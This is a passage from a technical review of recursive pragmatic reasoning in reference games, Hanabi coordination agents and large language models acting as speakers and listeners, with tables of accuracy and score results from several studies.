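### Reasoning on top of a finished code

After training, Kang and colleagues froze both networks and used them as S0 and L0. For each object in view, they shortlisted the speaker's most probable messages, up to a combined probability of 75%, and ran the recursion on the shortlist. Their speaker rule multiplies the lower-level listener's probability for the target by the previous speaker's probability for the message, so the speaker's preferences for certain messages carry over to the next level. The RSA version uses α = 1, and the iterated best response version always takes the best option.

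| Method | All games | Similar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Literal pair | 90.1% | 53.0% |
| Reasoning speaker, literal listener, both always taking the best option | 90.6% | 55.6% |
| RSA, two rounds | 90.9% | 54.0% |
| RSA, until it converges | 90.7% | 55.1% |
| Iterated best response, two rounds | 95.5% | 80.6% |
| Iterated best response, until it converges | 95.6% | 80.6% |
| Equilibrium selection, basic | 94.9% | 74.6% |
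| Equilibrium selection, sequential | 98.8% | 94.0% |

Scores on similar colours vary by two or three points between test runs, so the first four methods do not clearly differ. Going beyond two rounds changed nothing for either kind of reasoner. Replacing graded choice with strict choice at the same depth gained 26.6 points.

Strict choice did not help while the listener stayed literal, because L0 responded almost identically to all the messages the speaker might plausibly send for either object. The gain came when the listener reasoned too. Kang and colleagues did not report S1 paired with L1, so a single full round might have been enough.

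The equilibrium methods replace the chain of levels with a table of complete plans. A speaker's plan assigns a message to each object, and a listener's plan assigns an object to each message. Both players score zero unless the two plans succeed for every object in view. If they succeed, each player scores the probability that its own trained network gives to its plan, which favors plans close to what the network learned in training. The basic method looks for a pair of plans that no other successful pair beats for both players. Often more than one pair qualifies, so the sequential method lets the speaker use any message that stands for the same object in every equilibrium where it occurs.

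Sequential selection takes much more computation. With two objects and ten shortlisted messages, its table of plans has over 100,000 entries, while a round of recursion fills in 20. It also moves furthest from the original code. The average probability of the speaker's successful messages under S0 was 0.56 for the literal pair, 0.43 for iterated best response and 0.36 for sequential selection.

The extra accuracy came from distinctions the networks had already learned. With sequential selection, the speaker sent "okdcc" for some white targets and "okncc" for some yellow objects on the right. The networks had explored these messages during training, but the literal pair rarely benefited from them.

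### Does the cross-ratio explain the result?

Standard recursion at α = 1 preserves the lexicon's cross-ratios at any depth. If S0 treats two objects almost alike, their cross-ratio is near 1, and the listener stays close to guessing. That would explain RSA's 55.1%, but this explanation does not follow from the rule Kang and colleagues print.

Under their rule, L1 has the same cross-ratio as S1, and S2 multiplies the S1 and L1 tables together, so every round after the first squares the cross-ratio. Suppose S1 uses message 1 for 90% of yellow objects and 85% of white ones, and message 2 for the rest, which gives a cross-ratio of 1.6. If the listener guesses in proportion to its beliefs, S2 and L2 win 51% of games, S5 and L5 win 71%, and S7 and L7 win 97%. The standard rule would level off at about 51%.

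So the printed rule predicts that RSA will nearly solve this problem if it runs long enough. Kang and colleagues also give a more general formula, in which the habit term could stay fixed at S0. The cross-ratio then grows more slowly, but still without limit.

At least two explanations could reconcile this with the measured score. The experiment may have used something closer to the standard rule. Or, where S0's habits for two objects are almost identical, the first rounds may change the probabilities so little that a convergence test stops the recursion. Kang and colleagues say only that deterministic choice has the advantage in this game. The comparison shows that two rounds of deterministic choice beat any number of rounds of their graded choice, but it doesn't establish why.

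### A slightly wrong model of the partner

In these tests each agent reasoned with an exact copy of its partner's network, which real partners would not have. Kang and colleagues therefore had each agent train its own imitation of the other over 100,000 rounds. The imitation speaker's outputs were 96.6% similar to the real speaker's, and the imitation listener's were 97.0% similar to the real listener's.

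On similar colours, iterated best response fell from 80.6% to 68.6%, sequential selection from 94.0% to 69.9%, and the basic equilibrium method from 75.5% in this run to 58.1%. Kang and colleagues' description of iterated best response and sequential selection as fairly robust is generous, since iterated best response kept only a little over half of its gain over the literal pair's 53.0%, and sequential selection about two fifths. RSA fell only from 55.1% to 54.3%, because it had gained almost nothing over the literal pair in the first place.

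Wang and colleagues proved that small enough disagreements cause small losses. Their proof does not cover agents that always take their best option, so the fall does not contradict it.

### Learning the code and the reasoning together

If agents reason during training, their code can adapt to that reasoning. *Emergence of Pragmatics from Referential Game between Theory of Mind Agents* (Yuan, Fu and colleagues, 2020) trains a speaker, called the teacher, and a listener, called the student, in this way. Both see all the candidates, but in different orders so that they cannot signal by position. The teacher may send one symbol. In some games the candidates are sets of numbers, such as {1, 2, 4}, and in others they are pictures of objects that vary in colour, shape, size and location. There are as many symbols as attributes, so a symbol generally cannot stand for a whole object.

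The teacher network predicts what the student would believe after each possible symbol, and it favours the symbol with the highest expected reward. During training, the teacher receives the student's actual belief after each message and uses it to correct its predictions, but at test time it relies on its predictions alone.

The agents never learn at the same time. In each phase, the teacher trains with a fixed student, and then the student trains with the fixed teacher. Neither network contains an explicit hierarchy of levels, but each phase adds roughly a round of best responses:

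- After one phase, the teacher sends a symbol that fits only the target whenever such a symbol exists.
- After two, the student has learned this habit. If it does not receive a candidate's unique symbol, it rules that candidate out, which can make another symbol unique among those left.

In the three-face game, this elimination identifies the face with the hat first, then the face with glasses and a mustache, and finally the face with only a mustache. Strict best responses give the same order. Yuan, Fu and colleagues call these faces level 0, level 1 and level 2 targets.

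They compared their agents after three phases with two earlier designs that they rebuilt themselves.

| Agents | Four number sets | Four objects | Seven number sets | Seven objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher sees only the target | 79.1% | 86.9% | 64.2% | 77.3% |
| Teacher sees all candidates but does not model the student | 96.8% | 97.0% | 80.8% | 88.2% |
| Teacher and student adapt to each other | 98.9% | 99.6% | 93.2% | 97.4% |

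With four candidates, most of the improvement comes from letting the teacher see the distractors. Mutual modelling matters more with seven candidates. On the hardest tenth of those games, where the distractors most resemble the target, mutual modelling raised accuracy from 66.2% to 88.3% on number sets and from 68.2% to 94.1% on objects. The three designs also differ in ways other than their reasoning, such as the beliefs the teacher receives during training, so not all of this gain comes from recursion.

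The agents learned to reason only as deeply as the games rewarded. With four candidates, 3% of number-set games and 0.02% of object games had level 2 targets, and accuracy on those targets fell during training. Unlike an explicit recursion, which computes a second round of reasoning even when such cases are rare, a network needs examples to learn it.

The researchers also tested whether reasoning would make the code drift from meanings that people could read. They first taught the networks to use each symbol for one attribute and then let them adapt to each other. With four objects, 98.8% of the adapted teacher's symbols named a real attribute of the target, compared with 74.5% for the teacher that did not model the student. With seven objects, the shares were 98.1% and 79.1%. Accuracy was nearly the same for the two designs, at 98.6% and 97.0% respectively with four objects and 87.9% and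 88.8% with seven, so accuracy alone would not reveal the drift. Yuan, Fu and colleagues credit the preserved meanings to alternating training, in which one agent holds the current code fixed while the other improves.

### Levels in a card game

Both experiments test agents with the partner they trained with, or with a close imitation of it. The card game Hanabi provides a harder test because researchers have trained agents for it one reasoning level at a time and then paired them with unfamiliar partners.

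In the two-player game, each player holds five cards and sees only the partner's. Together they try to build a stack from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, for a maximum score of 25. They lose one of three lives when they play a card that does not fit, and losing all three usually means a score of zero. A player can use one of a limited number of tokens to give a hint, which names a colour or a rank and identifies every matching card in the partner's hand. Hints are ambiguous because "red" could refer to a card that the partner should play now or to one that does not fit. A partner who considers why the hint came at this moment may conclude that the card is safe to play.

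Agents trained only with copies of themselves develop private rules for such inferences. One set of agents averaged 23.97 points when each played with copies of itself, but 2.52 when paired with agents from other training runs.

Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, tried to prevent this with a hierarchy in which level 0 plays random legal moves and each higher level learns the best response to the level below. A random partner cannot use hints, so level 1 has no reason to give them. Level 2 can usefully hint to level 1, which reads hints literally, but it receives no purposeful hints itself. Level 3 is the first level whose partner gives hints worth interpreting. In this report's numbering, level 2 roughly speaks as S1 and listens as L0, and level 4 speaks as S2 and listens as L1, so each additional round of reasoning takes two levels.

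In *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), agents make different assumptions about past and future moves. A level 1 agent interprets every past move as if a random player had made it, so a hint conveys only its literal content. It plans its own moves assuming that its partner will play on as a competent level 1 agent. A level 2 agent interprets past moves as level 1's and expects a level 2 partner from then on, and higher levels follow the same pattern. An agent at level *n* therefore speaks roughly as Sₙ and listens as Lₙ₋₁. In theory, each level has one solution that every training run should reach.

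Hu, Lerer and colleagues show the difference in a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, but the light means nothing unless she and Bob have agreed on a code. She can also give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or quit and earn 1 point.

- Agents trained with themselves use the light. Separately trained pairs score 10 if their codes happen to match and −10 if they don't.
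- A level 1 agent that expects a random Bob quits.
- A level 1 off-belief agent pays to show Bob the pet and earns 5 with any partner trained in the same way.

### Scores with unfamiliar partners

The table shows average Hanabi scores by level. "Separate runs" pairs agents of the same level from different training runs. "Clone" pairs the agent with a network trained to imitate people's moves in games from an online platform. Cui and colleagues trained their hierarchy in two ways, either finishing each level before starting the next or training all levels at once.

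| Level | Off-belief, separate runs | Off-belief, clone | k-level in sequence, separate runs | k-level in sequence, clone | k-level at once, separate runs | k-level at once, clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.85 | 13.56 | 3.82 | 3.03 | 4.55 | 3.70 |
| 2 | 23.24 | 16.03 | 10.08 | 7.64 | 15.67 | 9.95 |
| 3 | 23.68 | 16.54 | 13.10 | 8.80 | 20.67 | 13.38 |
| 4 | 23.76 | 16.76 | 14.18 | 12.33 | 21.05 | 14.09 |
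| 5 | not reported | not reported | 17.17 | 13.03 | 22.14 | 15.86 |

Off-belief agents score nearly 21 with agents from other runs before they draw any inference from their partner's choices. Level 2, where they first draw such inferences, adds about two and a half points both with those agents and with the clone. Levels 3 and 4 together add about half a point with agents from other runs and 0.7 with the clone. The k-level agents keep improving over more levels, partly because they start with lower scores and each level adds less reasoning.

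Deeper levels can also suit a particular partner less well. Hu, Lerer and colleagues tested two more partners, one that mostly signals playable cards by colour and one that does so by rank. With the colour player, the off-belief score rose from 13.21 at level 1 to 21.78 at level 4. With the rank player, it peaked at 15.99 at level 2 and fell to 14.46 at level 4. Successive levels built up a colour-based convention, which helps only with partners who share it.

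A level trained with a fixed partner can also overfit to that partner. When Cui and colleagues trained levels in sequence, level 5 scored 22.77 with the level 4 agent it had trained with but 17.04 with level 4 agents from other runs. It lost all its lives in about 20% of games with those other agents, compared with 0.4% with its training partner. When all levels trained at once, the two scores were 23.47 and 23.16. Each agent's partner then kept changing during training, which exposed the agent to more situations and made arbitrary signals harder to rely on.

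Cui and colleagues also trained agents to play with a mixture of all lower levels. At level 5, these agents did worse than the simultaneous k-level agents, scoring 21.42 across separate runs and 14.59 with the clone. Most of their training partners were shallow and used hints poorly. Another agent, trained as a partner for the whole k-level hierarchy with most weight on the top two levels, scored 23.29 and 16.59. Training for several depths helped when most of the partners were competent.

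*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) used a tougher test with human-like partners. These were networks trained on over 100,000 two-player games between people, then improved with reinforcement learning that kept them close to human play. With these partners, level 4 off-belief agents averaged 21.04 points without using any human data. An agent trained to play with a model that imitates people, built from 1,858 released games, averaged 19.41. The human-like networks scored 22.76 with each other. The off-belief method works well, but the paper tested only level 4, so its results don't show how much of the score depends on depth.

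### Conventions that deeper levels do not reach

Scores do not show which inferences an agent has learned to draw. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) investigates these inferences by computing the probability that each played card would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. The convention gap is the failure rate predicted this way minus the actual one. It rose from 1.6 percentage points for level 1 off-belief agents to 21.7 for level 5, and was 26.2 for pairs of people. The higher-level agents played cards that looked riskier on a literal reading, yet failed less often than level 1. The gap does not directly measure the listener's reasoning, because it can also arise simply from a partner's tendency to hint at playable cards.

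Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, traced 75% of level 5's gap to one situation, in which a player immediately plays a card the partner has just hinted by colour. Under literal reasoning, 41.1% of these plays should fail, but only 0.8% did. Over the five levels, the agents gradually adopted the rule that a colour hint means "play this".

Fukushima and Puphal tested how much the rule contributed to the score by blocking these immediate plays at level 5. The average score fell by only 2.03 points, because the agents often played the same card a turn or more later. It fell by 5.77 points when the agents were never allowed to play a card known only by colour. Blocking the immediate plays at level 2 lowered the score by 1.21 points, so the convention already mattered at that level.

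On the conventions that people and agents share, human play was not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2. The clearest remaining difference was the finesse, in which one player gives a hint about a card and the partner responds by playing a different card that no hint has touched. In one set of human games, such plays after a colour hint should have failed 69.6% of the time on a literal reading, but they failed only 5.7% of the time. Level 5 agents rarely attempted finesses.

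Where people differed most from the agents, they differed from agents at every level, and modelling the difference as one of depth did not identify a depth for them, so people were not just reasoning further along the same chain. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the off-belief hierarchy may be unable to express a finesse, because agents at each level interpret a hint through the habits of the level below, and those habits concern the cards the hint touches. The people in these games belong to a community that publishes its conventions and teaches them to new players, so they did not have to derive the finesse from the literal meaning of a hint.

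## Large language models as speakers and listeners

Unlike the agents that invented their own code, which began with no word meanings, large language models begin with meanings for nearly every word, learned from text that people wrote for other people. Like the colour-game speaker, they can pick up some pragmatics by imitation, so a right answer does not show how deeply they reason.

Researchers have used large language models as speakers and listeners in three ways. Some ask a model to play the speaker or the listener. Others take the literal agents L0 and S0 from the model and compute the recursion outside it, which is the only one of the three approaches where the depth of recursion is known. Still others prompt or train the model to take its partner into account. All the pretrained models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are useful for comparing methods but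 a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

### Asking the model

In the party game Wavelength, a speaker sees a target on a scale from 0 to 100 between two opposite concepts and gives a clue. The listener sees the scale and the clue and guesses the target. In one problem, where the scale ran from "hot" to "cold" and the target was 70, the clue "early winter" led people to guess 76 on average. *On the Same Wavelength?* used 100 such problems and measured how far each guess fell from the target. The game resembles a reference game with numbers as the objects, except that guesses closer to the target count as better.

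For each problem, participants wrote five clues and the researchers added one. Guesses from 15 people determined which clue to keep, and 25 more people then guessed from that clue. Thirteen language models, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, guessed from the same clue. Larger models guessed better within each family, and the largest came close to human accuracy. Reasoning step by step before answering also helped. The average guesses of the best model in each family typically correlated with people's at over 0.9, but the models concentrated their probability on far fewer values than people did.

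Speaking was harder than listening, at least for Qwen3 32B, the model whose clues the researchers tested on people. On average, people missed the target by 15.5 points when the model wrote its clue directly, 14.2 when it reasoned first, and 9.0 when a person wrote the clue. This comparison favours the human clues, because each was the best of six, while each of these model clues was a single attempt.

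Models that describe objects in photographs have a similar weakness. Before extra training, the speaker in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* was far wordier than people and was understood less often. For one target it wrote "Man in pink shirt with short brown hair, looking left", where a person had written "pink shirt". In a sample of 50 descriptions, the researchers counted an average of about 13 unnecessary words per description.

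Older studies of smaller models also gave mixed results. *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* (2024) compared the scores that Llama 3 8B gives to descriptions from the TUNA corpus with those of an RSA speaker. The two correlated somewhat, but not enough to show that the model speaks pragmatically. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners* (2025) tested models as listeners and found promising results on colour patches for those with enough capacity, but interpreting colour words in context remained a major challenge.

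A listener that recognises its uncertainty about a message can ask for clarification. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) told three vision-language models (models that process images as well as text) to do so when uncertain. Even in these simple games, the models often failed to recognise their uncertainty or to act on it appropriately. Two of the models in the block-building study by Bila, Naszádi and colleagues also failed to act on their uncertainty.

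### What a shared history adds

People who repeatedly refer to the same objects shorten their descriptions and settle on names that outsiders may not understand. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can follow such names. It used transcripts of ten games in which people described twelve tangrams (abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes) over six rounds. Four open vision-language models read the earlier part of a transcript, with the correct answers, and chose the target of the next description. Nearly 400 people who had not played the original games did a similar task, but learned only whether each of their own choices was right.

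Without a transcript, the models did only slightly better than chance (one in twelve), while people chose well from the first round. The models' accuracy rose quickly to about 80% when they could read earlier rounds of the same game, but only to 30–50% when they read transcripts from other games. It also stayed low when the researchers removed earlier descriptions of the target from the same game's transcript. The models therefore needed to see how the same players had described the target before.

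This improvement does not require recursion. A literal listener with an updated lexicon would improve in the same way, because the transcript contains new pairings of words and figures. The models may not even have needed the pictures, since each tangram kept the same letter throughout and a model could match a new description to a similar earlier one and repeat its letter. When Vaduguru and colleagues trained a listener for their repeated games, they guarded against this shortcut by showing it the images a second time in a new order.

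The models' errors also differed from people's. With the rounds in their original order, the models' success on individual trials correlated with people's at 0.10 to 0.27, compared with 0.42 between two halves of the human sample. Both people and models did worse when the researchers shuffled the earlier rounds. The models did better with the rounds reversed than shuffled, but people did not.

Following a convention is easier for these models than creating one. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) describes how Zhao and Conwell had pairs of agents play a tangram game, using GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Human pairs improved their accuracy from 77% to 80% over six rounds, while the model pairs formed no comparable conventions. Because even the human gain was small, accuracy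 alone is a weak measure of whether a pair has formed a convention.

### The model as the literal agent

*On the Same Wavelength?* also used language models in an explicit recursion. For listeners, the researchers took the model's guesses as L0 and computed S1 and L1 from them, with α = 1, equal priors and no message costs. The model also wrote the shortlist of alternative clues, one for each possible value.

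This L1 was not significantly more accurate than the model on its own. To test whether poor alternatives were the cause, the researchers gave each model alternatives that a stronger or weaker one had written. Starting from its direct guesses, Qwen3 32B missed by 11.0 points with its own alternatives and by 11.3 with those of the much smaller Qwen3 4B, so their quality mattered little. The researchers suspect that the models' concentrated probabilities limited how much the recursion could help. They add that the models may already have been reasoning about alternatives, since some of the written reasoning does so explicitly.

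A small example shows why a confident mistake is hard to correct. Suppose only two values are possible, and L0 misreads a clue, giving the right value a probability of 5%. Each value also has another clue that L0 interprets correctly with a probability of 98%. At α = 1, L1 raises the right value's probability to only 9% and L2 to 14%, and further recursion never raises it above 34%. The probability rises because S1 has two good clues for the wrong value and splits its choices between them. At α = 2, L1 lowers the right value's probability to 0.5%, because a speaker who meant that value would almost always have used the better clue.

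The speaker gained much more from one round. S1 weighted each of its 32 candidate clues by its probability under S0 and by L0's probability of the target. The table shows the average distance between the guess and the target for Qwen3 32B's clues and for human ones. One S1 column uses candidates from direct answers, and the other uses candidates from step-by-step reasoning.

| Listener | Direct | S1, direct | Step by step | S1, step by step | Human clues |
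|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.5 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 12.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.2 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 8.6 | 8.5 |

When people interpreted the clues, S1 closed a little over half of the gap between the model's direct clues and human clues. For a target of 60 on a scale from "short" to "long", the model's direct clue was "jeans", which people placed at 84. S1 chose "novella", which they placed at 49. Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 32 further improved the clues for the best models.

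S1's clues appear better than people's when Qwen3 32B is the listener, but this result is misleading because the same model had scored the clues as L0. The error with S1's clues was 6.7 points lower than with the direct clues for that listener, and 3.6 points lower for human listeners. Small captioning networks showed the same pattern when a speaker's internal listener shared quirks with the listener used to test the speaker.

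The study stops at S1 and L1. *(RSA)²* compares listeners at different levels, using a language model as L0 to interpret remarks that may be ironic. In the ironic scenarios, the standard L0 gave the intended meaning a probability of only 0.48. The study's own listeners also estimate whether the speaker is being ironic, and they all gave the intended meaning more than 0.8. The best of them was what the study calls a literal listener, and it outperformed those with further rounds of recursion. It did worse on sincere remarks, giving the correct meaning 0.77 where the standard L0 gave it 0.95. For irony, then, estimating whether the speaker was being ironic helped more than extra depth.

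### The model as a source of alternatives

S1 needs a list of messages to compare. Small networks supply one by sampling captions, while a language model can write one for almost any topic. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) describes SAGE, a framework that combines this ability with explicit rules. In SAGE, language models called proposers write alternatives, and evaluators, which are typically also language models, judge them. Selectors, which are ordinary program steps, use these judgments to choose an answer.

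Their first test was a reference game in which text descriptions of scenes took the place of pictures. Each scene had an object with a shape, size, colour and position, in front of a coloured wall on a coloured floor, which allowed 12,348 combinations. The speaker had to distinguish the target from one, four or eight distractors that each differed from it in at most two features. The main model worked as follows:

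1. The proposer writes four or eight descriptions of the target without using the distractors.
2. The evaluator judges whether each description is true of each scene.
3. The selector computes the share of distractors that each description rules out.
4. If a description rules out all of them, the speaker sends it. Otherwise the proposer adds detail to the best descriptions and the cycle repeats, up to five times.

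This speaker is an S1 with infinite α and no message costs, because L0 is most likely to correctly interpret the description that rules out the most distractors. Repeating the cycle makes the message longer, but the speaker's recursion depth stays the same because every cycle uses the same literal listener.

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared this model with a version that chose among ten descriptions without repeating the cycle, and with a single prompt instructing the language model to solve the whole task step by step. All three used a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. They ran 100 games with each configuration, and one researcher checked by hand which distractors each final description ruled out.

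The single-cycle version did worst at every number of distractors. The repeating model beat the single prompt with four and eight distractors, but the difference was not significant with one. An explicit S1 with a poor shortlist can therefore do worse than prompting the model directly. The proposer wrote the candidates without using the distractors, whereas the single prompt could use them from the start.

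In games with four distractors, the model often kept adding detail after a person would have judged the description sufficient, because the evaluator wrongly classified it as still fitting another scene. Some descriptions from later cycles mentioned the same feature twice. Errors in the lexicon thus made the speaker more verbose, even though its rule for choosing was correct.

A second test measured how the model interprets plain and roundabout wording. For example, "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" suggests an unusual killing, because a speaker who meant an ordinary one would have said "killed". The model generated three simpler or more natural ways to express each possible meaning, ruled out any meaning that had a simpler expression, and chose the most likely remaining meaning. Across 15 short stories, it chose the expected meaning about 80% of the time for both kinds of wording. GPT-3.5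 on its own nearly always chose the ordinary meaning, so it was usually right about plain wording and usually wrong about roundabout wording. The rule performs one round of reasoning about the speaker's alternatives, but it ranks expressions by complexity instead of computing an RSA speaker's probabilities.

In three tests, Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the proposers reliably wrote useful alternatives, while the evaluators were better at intuitive judgments than at formal ones such as truth. They deliberately used an old model because they wanted to test the method, not achieve the best performance, and a newer model might judge truth much better. Deeper recursion would not fix such errors by itself, since every later level builds on the evaluator's judgments.

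### Training a model to consider its partner

A model can also learn from whether a listener understood it. Vaduguru and colleagues generated all their preference data from games between a speaker model and a listener model, mostly built on Gemma 3 12B. Each simulated game had four images and 20 turns, so every image came up as the target five times. In each turn:

1. The speaker writes four descriptions of the target, with the images and the earlier turns as input.
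2. The listener guesses the target from each description.
3. The shortest description that succeeds becomes the preferred one, and the method pairs it with every description that was longer or failed.
4. One of the four descriptions, with the listener's guess, joins the history for the next turn.

Training then makes the speaker more likely to write the preferred description in each pair. This speaker's messages became 41% shorter on photographs and 29% shorter on tangrams, while people's success rose by about 15% and 27%, respectively. By the fourth repetition of an image, people responded to its messages 52% faster on photographs and 35% faster on tangrams than to those of a model that did not adapt. A standard Gemma model trained to follow instructions communicated successfully about photographs, but it did not shorten its messages and kept introducing new words.

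The preferences never compare a description with an earlier one, so they don't directly reward reusing a name. Shorter descriptions can be rewarded because the listener also has the history. A phrase that would have been ambiguous in the first round may succeed in the fourth, and the shortest successful message is preferred. The speaker is still an S1 that learned from a listener's guesses, but the meaning the listener can attach to a short phrase changes during the game. When the speaker was trained only for brevity, the accuracy of a simulated GPT-5-mini listener fell to nearly chance.

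The choice of reward has equally large effects when the speaker describes each object only once. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* trained several S1-like speakers, all reasoning to the same depth, with an ordinary listener model that guessed the object after each word. Rewarding the whole description if any guess was right produced an average of 24.4 words and 85.0% accuracy with people. Rewarding only the words up to the first right guess cut descriptions to 2.0 words and accuracy to 66.8%. People took 11.3 seconds to find the object with the longer descriptions, compared with 3.9 seconds with human descriptions. Accuracy therefore doesn't measure the extra time listeners need.

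Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on a multi-turn game called Cooperative RSA. The speaker names one feature of the target per turn, and both players earn more if the listener identifies the target in fewer turns. For example, if the target has four relevant features and two turns would have been enough, finding it in three earns a quarter of the full reward. In their illustration, a listener hears "circle" and rules out a rough circle, presumably because it infers, as L1 would, that a speaker who meant the rough one would have said "rough".

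Their method adds a term to each training update that estimates how the change will affect the partner's next update. This accounts for how the partner will learn, which differs from adding rounds of reasoning within a game. Pairs that included a model trained this way received higher rewards, and the gain was slightly larger when that model was the listener. In Wavelength, by contrast, explicit recursion helped only the speaker. The games may explain the difference, since a speaker in Cooperative RSA can only name features, which leaves more for the listener to infer. The experiments compare training methods and do not vary reasoning depth.

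*PragReST* (2026) uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason counterfactually about an utterance. This training shifts their preference from literal readings to intended ones.

### Looking for deeper levels

No study appears to have compared reasoning depths beyond S1 and L1 for large language models in a reference game. The closest is a coordination study by Mu and colleagues, in which the agents exchange no messages. The researchers stopped at reasoning order 2 because higher orders are demanding and people rarely seem to go further.

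Another approach looks for depth in what a model writes before it answers. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) does this with a game in which two players try to choose the same word without communicating. A grader reads each model's written reasoning and records the highest level at which the model reasons about the other player. These levels count thoughts about thoughts, so they do not translate directly into L1 or S2.

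A level alone is an incomplete measure of a model's reasoning, as one graded example shows. A model playing a tailor had to match a surgeon's choice from "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". It chose "fabric", reasoning that the surgeon knew it was a tailor. The grader assigned level 1 because the model had considered what the surgeon knew but had not reasoned recursively. It also marked the reasoning as inconsistent with the game, since the surgeon did not know the tailor's profession. Deeper reasoning from the same false belief would have had the same flaw. Written reasoning may also leave out steps that the model performs internally, so a model with a low grade may still reason further.
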